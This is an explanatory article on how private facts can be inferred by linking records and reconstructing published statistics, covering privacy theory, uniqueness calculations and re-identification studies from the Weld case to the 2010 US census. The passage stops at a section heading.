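# Sensitive inferences from linked data, and how AI makes them easier

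## What it means to infer a fact from combined records

A sensitive inference from linked data is a private fact about a person, such as an illness, a pregnancy or a debt, that somebody works out by combining records that do not contain it. The records are often dull, for example attendance lists and addresses. Many are administrative data, meaning records that public bodies keep to run a service, including tax, benefit, health and census files. Concern about the practice dates from the decades when governments moved their paper files onto computers. It has grown again since language models, AI systems that read and write text, became able to search the web and compare what they find.

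Suppose that a city keeps a payroll file on its staff and also runs health clinics. The payroll file has names in it and nothing medical. (The people are fictional.)

| Name | Birth date | Postcode | Days absent in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Adler | 14 March 1981 | 4107 | 3, 10, 17 |
| Tomas Berg | 2 July 1975 | 4107 | 12 |
| Nadia Clarke | 9 November 1990 | 4212 | none |

The clinics keep a file of visits. Before anyone else sees it, a clerk deletes the patients' names.

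| Birth date | Postcode | Visits in March | Type of clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1981 | 4107 | 3, 10, 17 | addiction |
| 2 July 1975 | 4350 | 12 | heart |
| 9 November 1990 | 4212 | 5, 19 | fertility |

Someone can join the files by matching employees to clinic patients with the same birth date and postcode. Ruth Adler's row matches a patient whose three visits fall on the three days when Adler was away from work. Anyone with both tables would conclude that she attends an addiction clinic, although that information appears in neither table.

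The match for Berg is less clear. He has the same birth date as the heart patient, and his one absence falls on the day of the visit, but the postcodes differ. He may have moved house and told only one of the two offices, or the patient may be a stranger with the same birth date. Clarke has the same birth date and postcode as the fertility patient but missed no work in March. She may have gone in the evening, or the patient may be a neighbour with the same birth date.

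Matching rows in this way is called record linkage. It means finding the records in different files that belong to the same person and joining them. *Information Leakage in Data Linkage* (Christen, Schnell and Vidanage, 2025) traces the technique to the 1950s. Birth date and postcode are quasi-identifiers, details that do not name a person but help to single one out. They are also prone to errors. The paper gives the example of a health database with a John Eliott of London and an education database with a Jon Elliott of Brixton, whose birth dates are six months apart. Linkage software has to score how similar two such rows are and then determine whether they describe the same person.

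Matching Adler's name to the nameless clinic row is re-identification. Then concluding that she has an addiction is attribute inference, which means deriving a fact about a person that no source states. The clinic file gives the type of clinic but no diagnosis. Auxiliary data is anything else the person making the inference knows or can look up. For someone who starts from the clinic file, that includes the payroll file and a colleague's remark that Adler is never in on Mondays.

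Auxiliary data is the hardest of these to guard against, because the body releasing a file cannot see it. The National Academies panel report *Federal Statistics, Multiple Data Sources, and Privacy Protection* (2017) describes an agency that carefully anonymises and publishes a file without knowing that a second agency holds a confidential one. If somebody later combines the two files and publishes results, the odds of identifying a person in the first file may change, even though the first agency has done nothing new.

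Christen and colleagues describe a case much like that of the payroll and the clinic. Researchers want to study the job prospects of people with HIV. A linkage unit, an organisation trusted to match records, receives quasi-identifiers such as names and addresses from an employment database and a database of HIV patients, but no job or medical details. It then tells each database's owner which records matched, so that the owner can send those records on. From that message alone, the owner of the employment database learns who in it probably has HIV. Encrypting the names and addresses does not help, because the owner still learns which records matched. If a register of taxpayers replaced the HIV database, the people without a match would be exposed instead, since they might not have paid tax.

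### Combined records and published statistics

People use the phrase "aggregated data" for two things. Privacy lawyers usually mean combined records, which bring together data about one person from several sources, like Adler's joined row. Statisticians usually mean published statistics, which are counts and averages over many people, like a census table. Combined records can expose a person directly, while published statistics name nobody but may still let someone work backwards to an individual.

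The National Academies panel uses two characters, Alice and Bob, to distinguish privacy breaches from other inferences about a person. In its example, a medical study finds that a certain gene raises the risk of an illness. If the results allow a reader to work out that Alice, who took part, has the illness, the panel calls that a breach of her privacy, because nobody could have learned it had she stayed out. Bob has put his own genetic data online, and the study now implies that he is at higher risk. The panel does not count this as a breach, because the inference follows from a fact about people in general. This is a sensible rule for deciding what a statistical agency may publish, but it is less comforting to Bob, who may not much care whether his insurer learned of the risk from his record or from other people's.

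Published statistics can reveal a fact about one person. The panel imagines a small town that publishes its level of a pollutant that only cars produce. Someone who knows how much every inhabitant but one has driven can, in theory, calculate how much the remaining person has driven. In practice, wind and rain would make the result less accurate, but the panel stresses that people can still draw inferences from published statistics even after an agency has destroyed the underlying records.

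### Who can make the inference

An outsider with published data starts with a file without names or a set of tables, and has to find the names elsewhere. Christen and colleagues mention social network sites, telephone directories and voter lists as places to look. They also note that the combination of postcode, age and education level alone may be enough to single out some people.

An official with lawful access to both files has a much easier task, because one of the files already contains the names. The safeguards are mostly rules, training and supervision. Christen and colleagues list reasons why an employee might look anyway, including boredom, curiosity about a neighbour or a past lover, money and blackmail. Rules can also change after people have come to rely on them, and Christen and colleagues cite what happened to official statistics in the Netherlands during the Second World War.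 The law professor Daniel Solove (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* that a government could use AI to infer extensive data about a person from information it holds or finds online.

Someone using a web-connected AI model may not have the records to be combined or know how to match them, but the model does the searching and comparing. In *Expanding the paradigm*, Zeide (2025) lists the surfacing of sensitive inferences about individuals as one of the privacy problems of generative AI.

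This third party largely changes how much effort it takes to combine records, and the need for that effort has long protected people. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum pointed out in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998) that paper court and vehicle records were open to all, but few people travelled to a courthouse to copy them. In 1989, the US Supreme Court similarly refused to treat an FBI criminal-history summary as public merely because its contents were scattered through public files. The Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* reproduces the passage in which the Court saw "a vast difference" between records found through a diligent search and a computerized summary in one place. Computers removed the need to travel to the courthouse, and a capable model could remove much of the reading and matching that remained.

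### Why people count it as a harm

If neither the payroll file nor the clinic file harmed Adler on its own, it takes some argument to show that the two together do. The most direct account is Solove's. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2005), he sorted the things people call privacy violations into types, one of which is aggregation, or gathering information about a person. As the Open Rights Group quotes him, "the whole becomes greater than the parts", because analysis of the combined pieces can reveal facts that the person did not expect anyone to know when she gave up each piece. On this view, aggregation wrongs her by defeating a reasonable expectation. Adler gave her birth date to both the clinic and her employer, and nothing in either exchange warned her what the two records could reveal together.

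Nissenbaum's explanation depends on where information belongs. People readily tell a doctor about their symptoms and a bank about their income, but object when the same details turn up somewhere else. She uses the term contextual integrity for when people respect the norms that govern such exchanges. Combining records almost always breaks these norms because it moves information out of the setting in which a person gave it. It also allows conclusions that no single setting would support. She notes that one can infer a good deal about a person's recent life from their purchase of a home pregnancy test.

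Her main example was a database on disc that the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced in 1990. It covered about 120 million people in the United States and included their addresses, ages, household incomes and buying habits. Some of this information was inferred. About 30,000 people wrote to protest. The companies withdrew the product in January 1991, before it went on sale, but maintained that it would not have violated anyone's privacy.

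A later version of the theory describes any flow of information by five features: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of data, and the terms on which it passes, such as consent or legal duty. When Adler's visit dates go from the clinic to the payroll office, the data stay the same but the recipient and the terms change. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) concede in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that inference is a problem even for this theory. Even if every flow is proper, someone may still draw an improper inference from the combined data, as with Adler's diagnosis, which nobody sent to anyone. Engelmann and Nissenbaum propose regulating the recipients and what they may do, as US health privacy rules already do, because rules that protect only certain types of data fail once people can infer the protected type from unprotected data.

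Long before privacy scholars wrote about it, intelligence officers knew that scraps of information with little value on their own can gain significance in combination. They called this idea "mosaic theory," and David Pozen traced its history in American secrecy law in the *Yale Law Journal* (2005). Agencies used the theory to justify withholding items that looked harmless individually under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government documents. The FBI ran a test called Operation Mosaic, which its director, William Webster, described in a 1982 article. The appeals judge Williams later mentioned that article in an opinion.

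Privacy advocates then used the same argument against the government. In *United States v. Maynard*, a federal appeals court held that following a car by GPS over a long period was a search requiring a warrant, even though tracking it at any single moment was not. The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* and based its decision on the physical attachment of the device, but according to Just Security, separate opinions by Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some form of the mosaic approach. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, observed that nobody disputes the theory as a statement of fact; the disagreement is over what it justifies.

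Many people see little reason to restrict the combining of public information. Nissenbaum, who disagrees, summarizes their argument: a person who has shown something openly cannot later forbid others to notice it, write it down or compare notes. Stopping those others would restrict their freedom, and perhaps their speech, to protect someone's feelings. The philosopher William Parent went further, arguing that information already documented in a public place "cannot without glaring paradox be called private".

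Nissenbaum replies that this argument misunderstands what people agreed to. Shoppers accept that others in the queue will see into their trolley, but they have not agreed to let a company record, sell and analyse every purchase. The law can let people display something without giving up control of it, as copyright does.

That reply is strong against a data broker. It has less force against the city official who may lawfully read both files, because nobody can order a person who knows two things not to notice what follows from them. A rule can forbid matching the files for the whole staff or acting on the result. Even then, somebody has to decide how much combining is too much, the question Kerr (2011) put to the *Maynard* court in *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment to Disclosure of Stored Records*. *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, by the legal scholar Ryan Calo, offers a narrower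 test that some sceptics could accept. It counts two things as harm: the unwelcome sense of being watched, and the unanticipated or coerced use of information against the person it concerns. By that standard, Adler is plainly harmed if she is dismissed because of the inference, but suffers little or no harm if it goes unused and she never hears of it.

Mistaken inferences harm people too. A manager might decide that Clarke is the fertility patient, expect her to take a long leave, and pass her over for promotion. If the patient is really a neighbour with the same birthday, Clarke has lost the promotion because of a mistake, and she has no reason to suspect that a file she does not appear in played a part. Solove's taxonomy lists the harm of false information separately, as distortion.

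Errors also accumulate when one inference depends on another. If the match between two files is right nine times in ten, and the inference from type of clinic to illness is right nine times in ten, the conclusion is right only about eight times in ten (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, if the errors are independent). Engelmann and Nissenbaum make this point about AI systems that infer movement from phone sensors and then emotion from movement. They add that somebody has to choose the cut-off for applying a label, so a person with an 80% score belongs to the category if the cut-off is 79% but not if it is 81%. For these reasons they reject the claim that AI can infer everything from everything.

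### Three remedies

In 1973, an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, led by the computer scientist Willis Ware, published an early and influential response, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The report proposed five principles of fair information practice. No system of personal records should be secret. People should be able to find out what a record holds about them and how an organisation uses it, prevent its use for a new purpose without their consent, and correct it. The organisation should keep the record reliable and guard against misuse. The National Academies panel credits the report with leading to the Privacy Act, the main US law on federal agencies' records.

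The committee knew that people feared the Social Security number would be used to assemble dossiers from scattered files. It called assembling them "a more difficult technical feat than most laymen realize", but still saw a strong case for discouraging linkage until better safeguards existed.

Two of the remedies now available come from those principles. Under notice, the city would tell Adler and her colleagues what it collects about them and how it will use it. Purpose limitation would stop the city from freely using data it collected for medical care in staff management. Differential privacy came later, from computer science. It adds a measured amount of random noise to a published result so that the result barely depends on any one person's record.

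## The mathematics of why combined records reveal more

Ruth Adler's payroll row matched only one patient because nobody else in the clinic file had her birth date and postcode. Simple counting gives an idea of how often that happens.

### How few details single a person out

Official files commonly contain a person's sex and full date of birth. With 365 birthdays, two sexes and 80 possible ages, there are 365 × 2 × 80 = 58,400 combinations, leaving out leap days and people over 80. Suppose that 7,500 people live in a postcode and that every combination is equally likely. Any one neighbour has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing a given resident's combination. The resident is unique if none of the 7,499 neighbours shares it, and the probability of that is

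(1 − 1/58,400)^7,499 ≈ e^(−7,499/58,400) ≈ 0.88.

So about 88% of residents would be the only person in the postcode with their sex and date of birth. Someone searching for a particular resident would succeed about 94% of the time, because a guess between two people with the same combination is still right half the time.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made this kind of calculation famous. Her paper *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) used the 1990 US census to estimate that 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million, were likely to be unique by sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code, the American postcode. Her figure is almost the same as the 88% above, but her method was rougher. She had the number of people in each ZIP code in eight age bands, and she compared each number with the possible combinations of sex and date of birth. The band from 19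 to 24 covers six years, so it has 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had 4,380 people or fewer in that band, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. If it had more, she counted none.

Sweeney's rule can both overcount and undercount unique people. Some people must share a combination when there are more people than combinations, but people can easily share one even when there are fewer. (A group of 23 has an even chance of including two people with the same birthday, although there are 365 possible birthdays.) In a ZIP code with exactly 4,380 people aged 19 to 24, only about 37% of them would be unique if their birthdays fell at random, but the rule counts all of them as unique, and would count none if one more person in that age group lived there. Since 87% of the population lived below the thresholds, the overcounting probably outweighs the undercounting.

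*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the exercise with finer data and got 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for 1990. Golle had the number of males and females of each age in years in every ZIP code, so he only had to assume that births are spread evenly over the year. If n women of the same age live in a ZIP code, the expected share whose birthday is unique among them is (364/365)^(n−1), which is 76% for 100 women and 58% for 200. Golle found that the typical American under 50 belongs to a group of about 200 people with the same sex, ZIP code and year of birth. Older people are easier to single out, which matters for medical files because so many patients are older.

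Golle could not explain why his figure was so far below Sweeney's because he lacked details of her method. He suspected that the 1990 ZIP code tables grouped ages too coarsely. Her all-or-nothing rule probably accounts for much of the difference. At the county level, their figures are close, at 18% for Sweeney and 15% for Golle.

His results also give a sense of which details do the damage:

| What is known besides sex | Unique within a county | Unique within a ZIP code |
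|---|---|---|
| Complete birth date | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Birth month and year | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Birth year alone | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The even-spread formula gives too high a figure because people are not spread evenly across ZIP codes or ages. For this reason, the science writer Brian Hayes (2014) called his similar calculation, which assumed 10,000 people per ZIP code and gave 87%, only a crude approximation. Large ZIP codes hold a large share of the population, and the formula gives just 33% for one that Sweeney mentions in Massachusetts, with 65,001 residents. She also mentions a university ZIP code in New York State where 4,666 of the 5,418 residents were between 19 and 24. If ages were spread evenly, 91% of the residents would be unique. But the students share only 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex, so only about a third of them would be unique.

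Being unique is also different from being identified. *Science* printed several letters on this point, and *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) summarises the dispute. Sceptics argue that a record that is unique in a released file may also fit somebody outside it, so a match could be a coincidence. They add that uniqueness does not help a searcher who does not know the details that make somebody unique. The paper accepts both points but argues that they are less reassuring than they sound. If the searcher knows the details and the target is in the file, a unique match is right whether or not the searcher can be sure of it.

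Hayes reports a related objection from Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University, who argues that nobody can prove a combination unique without a complete register of the population. Voter lists, a common source of names, are far from complete. That is a good reason not to convict anyone on three matching facts, but Hayes thinks even a tentative identification breaks a promise of confidentiality. The objection is still a reason not to assume that someone like Nadia Clarke is the fertility patient, since the match may be a coincidence.

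Every further detail multiplies the number of possible combinations. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019), Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. A popular rule of thumb measures identifying information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 33 bits can distinguish 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, people. But this rule, too, assumes that people are spread evenly across the combinations. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (2025), the same researchers tested an estimate of this kind on 400 datasets and found that its error was on average about 11 times that of a model that allowed for uneven data.

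### A fact that neither file contains

The clinic file already held something sensitive about Adler, and the match only supplied her name. In other cases, neither file contains the sensitive fact, and someone can learn it only by comparing them.

In a hypothetical town, half the people are Catholic. An old school file records whether each person was Catholic as a child, and the current tax file records whether they are Catholic now, because the town collects church tax. The secret is whether a person has changed religion, and comparing the two records reveals it. To keep the numbers simple, half the town has converted in this example, in equal numbers each way.

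| School file: Catholic? | Tax file: Catholic? | Converted? | Share of the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 1/4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1/4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1/4 |
| No | No | No | 1/4 |

A tax official who sees "yes" learns nothing about conversion, because half of the people with that entry have converted, just like half of the town. The same goes for a teacher with the school file. Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For an entry X and a secret Y, it is

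I(X : Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ],

where the sum runs over every possible pair of values and p is the probability of each. For the school file alone, each of the four pairs of entry and secret has probability 1/4, and the probabilities of the entry and the secret multiply to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the file gives 0 bits. The tax file also gives 0 bits. With both entries, each row of the table has probability 1/4, while the separate probabilities multiply to 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the total is 1 bit, which is everything there is to know.

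*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) treats this as the standard example of synergy, which is information that the whole carries but none of its parts does. Griffith and Koch had genes and nerve cells in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to government files. An official who checked either file alone for any link with conversion would correctly find none, but would be wrong to conclude that the file was safe to release.

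The result also holds when conversion is rare. If 1 person in 200 has changed religion, again in equal numbers each way, each file alone still gives exactly 0 bits about who converted. The pair gives only 0.045 bits, because an outsider who guessed "no" for everyone would already be right 99.5% of the time. But that figure is an average over the whole town, and comparing the files still shows with certainty who converted. Researchers have simulated a similar inference from changes in a person's recorded sex across linked censuses.

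Few pairs of real files are this clean. Suppose instead that a secret is true only when both entries are "yes", as when a benefit goes only to people who are both disabled and poor. If the entries are independent and each is "yes" half the time, each one alone gives 0.31 bits about who qualifies. Together they give 0.81 bits, more than the 0.62 they give separately. How much a linkage reveals also depends on what else is already available. If a third file lists the people who qualify, joining the first two adds nothing to it.

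Two files can also expose someone by elimination. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes two hypothetical hospitals that publish patient records without names. Each hospital makes ages and ZIP codes less precise until every patient matches several others on those details, a safeguard called k-anonymity, where k is the minimum group size. Alice's employer knows her age, her ZIP code and that she went to both hospitals. Four records in the first file match her, with three different diagnoses among them, and six match her in the second, with four diagnoses. AIDS is the only diagnosis on both lists, so the employer can infer that Alice has it.

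They then tried this on two collections of census records, with occupation as the secret. They put the same 5,000 people into two separately anonymised releases with groups of at least five. Comparing the occupations listed for each person's two groups left only one possible occupation for about 12% of those people in one collection and about 60% in the other. Larger groups lowered both shares. The figures depend on the attacker knowing which group each person is in. For one common way of forming groups, a simple method found the right group about 70% of the time.

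### Why most flags for a rare trait are wrong

So far the records have been free of errors. Suppose an agency links files on a million people to find those with a condition that 0.2% of them have. The matching finds all 2,000 people with the condition and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest.

| | Has the condition | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 9,980 | 11,980 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 988,020 | 988,020 |
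| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system has perfect recall, meaning it finds everyone with the condition, but its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only 17% because the condition is rare. If 20% of people had it, the same system would flag 200,000 people correctly and 8,000 by mistake, and 96% of its flags would be right. For even half of its flags to be right when 0.2% of people have the condition, the system would have to cut its false flag rate from 1% to about 0.2%.

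A flag can do harm even when it is usually wrong. Being flagged raises a person's estimated chance of having the condition from 1 in 500 to 1 in 6, which may be enough for an insurer or employer to turn that person away. The 9,980 flagged people without the condition would be treated the same way.

More data can help if its errors are independent. Suppose the agency adds another file that confirms every true case and also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Only about 100 of the 9,980 mistakes would pass both checks, and 95% of the remaining flags would be right. But if the wrong address in both files came from the same form, the new file would confirm the old mistake. Government files often share sources like this, so agreement between two files may be weaker evidence than it seems.

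Wrong matches also become more common as the pool of candidates grows, which makes small tests misleading. Rocher and colleagues give the example of a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, and they forecast that it would identify 21% in a group of 10,000. How much accuracy falls depends heavily on the kind of data. They forecast that one face-recognition system could pick the right person out of the world's population from a single photograph 62% of the time. A method for recognising authors by their writing, tested on 500 people, loses accuracy quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates.

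### Working back from published statistics

Statistics offices rely on large totals to hide individuals, but subtracting one total from another can sometimes reveal them. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a chapter of course material on privacy, gives the example of an employer that can ask its health insurer for totals. The insurer reports that 417 employees who joined before 10 December have lupus, and that 418 who joined before 11 December do. If only one person joined on 10 December, the employer knows that person's diagnosis. A total that the insurer updated every day would reveal the same information without a targeted query.

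Averages can also reveal facts about individuals. Suppose a street has three residents, and the statistics office publishes their median age as 24, their mean age as 36 and the oldest age as 66. The ages add up to 3 × 36 = 108, so the youngest resident must be 108 − 24 − 66 = 18, although the office did not publish that age. The median and mean alone would have left 25 possibilities for the youngest resident's age, from 0 to 24.

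Simson Garfinkel, John Abowd and Christian Martindale took this further in ACM Queue in 2018. They invented a block of seven people and a table of the kind a census office might publish, with the smallest counts left blank. Three of the residents are men with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44. By their count, those two figures cut the possible combinations of the men's ages from 317,750 to 30. They then turned the whole table into a set of equations and ran a solver, a program that searches for values that fit every equation at once. Only one set of seven people fitted, with each person's age, sex, race and marital status. One free solver found it in under a tenth of a second on a 2013 laptop. When they left one more figure blank, there were two possible answers.

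Making published figures slightly wrong is not enough to protect people's secrets if a statistics office answers too many questions, as the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) explains the result with a file of n people. The file contains one secret yes/no entry for each person, along with ordinary details that the attacker already knows and that differ from person to person. The attacker may ask for counts, such as how many people over 40 have a "yes". If the attacker gets a count for every possible group of people, and no count is off by more than a fraction α of n, then the attacker can work out the secret entry of all but 4αn people.

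With 100 people and answers that are off by at most 5, this means at least 80 correct entries. The attacker looks for any list of 100 entries that fits all the answers to within 5. Suppose a list has 21 mistakes. Then at least 11 of them go the same way, for example 11 people marked "no" who are really "yes". One of the questions was about exactly those 11 people. The true count is 11, so the published answer was at least 6. The count from the list is 0, which is more than 5 away, so the attacker rejects the list. Every list with more than 20 mistakes is rejected in the same way. The true list always fits, so the search always succeeds.

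This version needs an impractical number of questions, because n people can form 2^n groups. For 300 people, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dinur and Nissim also proved a more practical version, in which the attacker asks about random groups. The number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of people, and an ordinary computer can do the search, but the answers must be more accurate, with errors well below the square root of n. That means errors well below 100 (1%) for 10,000 people and well below 1,000 (0.1%) for a million. A table of exact counts meets that standard.

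The attack works only under certain conditions, so an office can sometimes avoid it. According to Cohen and colleagues, simple lists of totals, such as the number of people in each age group, can escape the attack, while counts that combine several traits can be vulnerable. An office could also answer every question from a random half of its records. Nobody could then recover the other half, and the answers would stay accurate to within 5% for an enormous number of questions. But Cohen and colleagues point out that the answers could still reveal everything about the people in the chosen half, so preventing reconstruction does not necessarily protect privacy.

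How much a given accuracy reveals also depends on how rare the secret is. Getting 80% of entries right is much better than guessing when half the people have the secret. If only 0.2% have it, marking everyone "no" is already right 99.8% of the time, and the theorem doesn't guarantee anything better unless the answers are accurate to within 500 people in a million.

### How often real files meet these conditions

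Theory alone cannot show how much combined records reveal. The formula for uniqueness gives 88%, but census data give 63% because of how Americans are distributed across ZIP codes and ages. Ganta and colleagues could not find a good theoretical model of their attack, because the anonymising software groups people in ways that are hard to analyse. They expected the attack to do more damage when the secret had more possible values. But it did more damage when the secret was a person's industry, with 145 values, than when it was their occupation, with 247, because people were spread more evenly across the industries.

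Dinur and Nissim's theorem also does not show whether a particular office's tables are varied and accurate enough for someone to reconstruct the records behind them. Two decades after the proof, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* what they call the first demonstration by a national statistical agency that such reconstruction is feasible at scale. No equivalent test exists for most pairs of government files. Theory alone cannot establish how many of their entries are wrong, whether the two files share errors, or what the official comparing them already knows about the people in them.

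## Tests on published data, from health records to the census

Some researchers have tried to put names back on records that a government or company published without them. In the best-known early test, Latanya Sweeney looked for Governor William Weld of Massachusetts in the medical records of state employees. The Group Insurance Commission, which buys their health insurance, had released the records without names but with each patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for twenty dollars. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney could therefore attach Weld's name to the diagnoses, procedures and medications in the record with those details.

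Voter lists are incomplete, so an unregistered man with the same details could in principle have been the patient. But Sweeney's method did not depend on a careless mistake in the file. Her earlier article, *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality*, had warned that data can look anonymous and still match other databases on the details that remain. Removing more of those details does not always prevent such matches. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues correctly re-identified about 25% of the records in a subset of an environmental health study that met the US standard for removing identifying details.

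In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified people by their film ratings instead of their birth dates. Netflix, then a DVD rental and streaming service, had published its users' ratings without names, while the film site IMDb showed ratings next to users' names. The two researchers could match the files because few people rate the same collection of films, and the method worked even when some of the ratings were inaccurate. The match linked one person's name to ratings of sensitive films that the person had posted on Netflix but not on IMDb.

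### Australian medical bills

In August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published 30 years of publicly funded medical and pharmacy bills for about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population. It took more precautions than Netflix, encrypting the ID numbers of patients and doctors, deleting some rare events and shifting every date by up to two weeks. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne broke the encryption of the doctors' numbers, and the department took the file offline. They then showed in *Health Data in an Open World* that an outsider could identify patients without breaking any encryption.

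Teague searched for herself first. The file had 17,310 women with her year of birth. Only 59 of them had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of the 59 lived in her state. None of those 23 matched her children's exact birthdays, even allowing for the shifts in the file's dates, so she was not in the file. If she had been, the kind of facts found on a Wikipedia page would have been enough to identify her.

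The team then collected reports of childbirths, sports injuries and operations from web pages and news stories about well-known Australians and ran 43 searches. Seven returned exactly one patient. A file covering a tenth of the population should contain about four of any 43 people, so some of the seven may be other patients whose records happened to match.

Less famous people were exposed too. More than 55,000 mothers in the file had a unique combination of birth year and childbirth dates. Shifting the dates by up to 90 days would still have left more than 9,000 of them unique, and it would have spoiled the data for many studies of pregnancy. Culnane and colleagues thought anyone with the skills of a computing graduate could have done the matching. The government's response included a bill to make re-identifying its published data a crime, with no general exemption for researchers. The bill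 had not passed when Culnane and colleagues published their report in December 2017.

### Turning census tables back into records

The Massachusetts, Netflix and Australian files all had separate records for each person. Statistical agencies long assumed that census tables were safer because they contain only counts, and the US Census Bureau still assumed this in 2010. When it released individual records, it included only a 10% sample and gave no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. But it published tables for individual census blocks, the smallest areas on its map, some of which have only one resident.

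The Bureau protected the tables mainly by swapping. Before compiling them, it exchanged the locations of some households, especially unusual ones that would be easy to recognise. The tables are therefore accurate counts of a slightly altered file.

Abowd and colleagues, all employees or contractors of the Bureau at the time, tried to recover the records in that file from the tables. They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables, or about 5 billion of the 150 billion published figures. Eighteen of the sets covered blocks and sixteen covered census tracts, which are groups of blocks.

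The simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that it has a single resident, who is White. Another shows a White man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that the resident is not Hispanic. Together, the three tables give a complete record of one person, which no single table contains.

A census block in Jefferson County, Alabama, has 16 residents. The table of sex by age shows one man aged 67 to 69, and so does the same table for White residents only. A third table shows that nobody in the block is Hispanic. Anyone who knows that a man of that age lives at a certain address in the block can therefore learn his race and ethnicity. The other 15 records can be worked out from the tables in the same way.

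For larger blocks, Abowd and colleagues used a solver to find a set of residents that fitted every table, as in the ACM Queue example of an invented block of seven people.

Other sets of residents might fit the same tables, though. So the researchers also had the solver find the two sets that fit every table and differ as much as possible. If the largest possible difference is zero, only one set fits. This was true of 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. The check uses only published tables, so an outsider could also run it and learn which blocks have only one possible set of residents.

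Blocks with only one solution are small, averaging about 22 residents, so they make up 70% of all blocks but contain only 31% of the population. Publishing more tables would increase their number. When the researchers left out two of the 34 sets of tables, the number of people in such blocks fell from 97 million to 83 million. For the country as a whole, they calculated that at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could differ from the file used to make the tables.

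The match is exact only for the details in the records, which give single years of age up to 21 and age groups such as 30 to 34 after that. It is also a match with the swapped file, which sometimes differs from what people told the census. Abowd and colleagues had access to the original answers and found that 91.9% of the rebuilt records agreed with them on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. That share fell to 74% in blocks with fewer than ten people, where swapping had changed the most. When the exact age also had to match, only 46.6% of all the rebuilt records agreed.

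### Attaching names

The rebuilt records have no names. Abowd and colleagues simulated an attacker who has a list of people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates and wants to learn their race and ethnicity. The attacker finds a rebuilt record that matches a listed person's block, sex and age and copies its race and ethnicity.

The test used two lists. One combined files that the Bureau had bought from four data companies between 2009 and 2011. It was not very accurate, and only 37% of its entries matched a census record for the same person in the same block with the same sex and age group. The other came from the census itself, to simulate an attacker with perfect information.

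On average, the attack was little or no better at guessing race and ethnicity than a simpler method, which ignored the rebuilt records and assigned each person the most common race and ethnicity in their block. With the perfect list, the attack was right 77.9% of the time and the simpler method 76.6%. With the bought list, the attack was right 41.2% of the time and the simpler method 45.9%. The simpler method works as well as it does because neighbours in the United States are often of the same race.

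However, the averages don't show that this simple guess never works for some people. On a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" for everyone is right nine times out of ten but always wrong for the Asian resident. If that person had not answered the census, the tables would show no Asian residents, so an attacker who correctly infers the person's race from the tables must be using the person's own answer. The National Academies panel applied the same test to Alice, who took part in the medical study.

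Abowd and colleagues used the confidential file to identify the 3.4 million people, about 1% of the population, who were most exposed in this way. Each differed from their block's majority in race or ethnicity, was the only person in the block of their sex and age group, and lived in a block with only one solution. The table shows how often each method was right when the attacker had the perfect list.

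| How the attacker guesses race and ethnicity | Right, all people | Right, the 3.4 million |
|---|---|---|
| From the rebuilt records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| The most common in the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| At random, in proportion to the block's mix | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The 95% is precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that were right. The attacker could make a guess for only 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people. For the others, the swapped file had nobody of the right sex and age group in the right block. About 2.3 million of the guesses were right, so recall was 68%. The bought list had 908,000 of the 3.4 million in the right block. The attacker guessed correctly for 560,000 of them, and precision was again 95%.

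An outsider would not know in advance who belonged to the 3.4 million, only which rebuilt records looked unusual for their block. Swapping could have put some of those records there, so the success rate on them might be lower than 95%. The comparison with guessing still holds, because the tables revealed something about people who differ from their neighbours that general knowledge of the block could not.

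### The case that it was mostly chance

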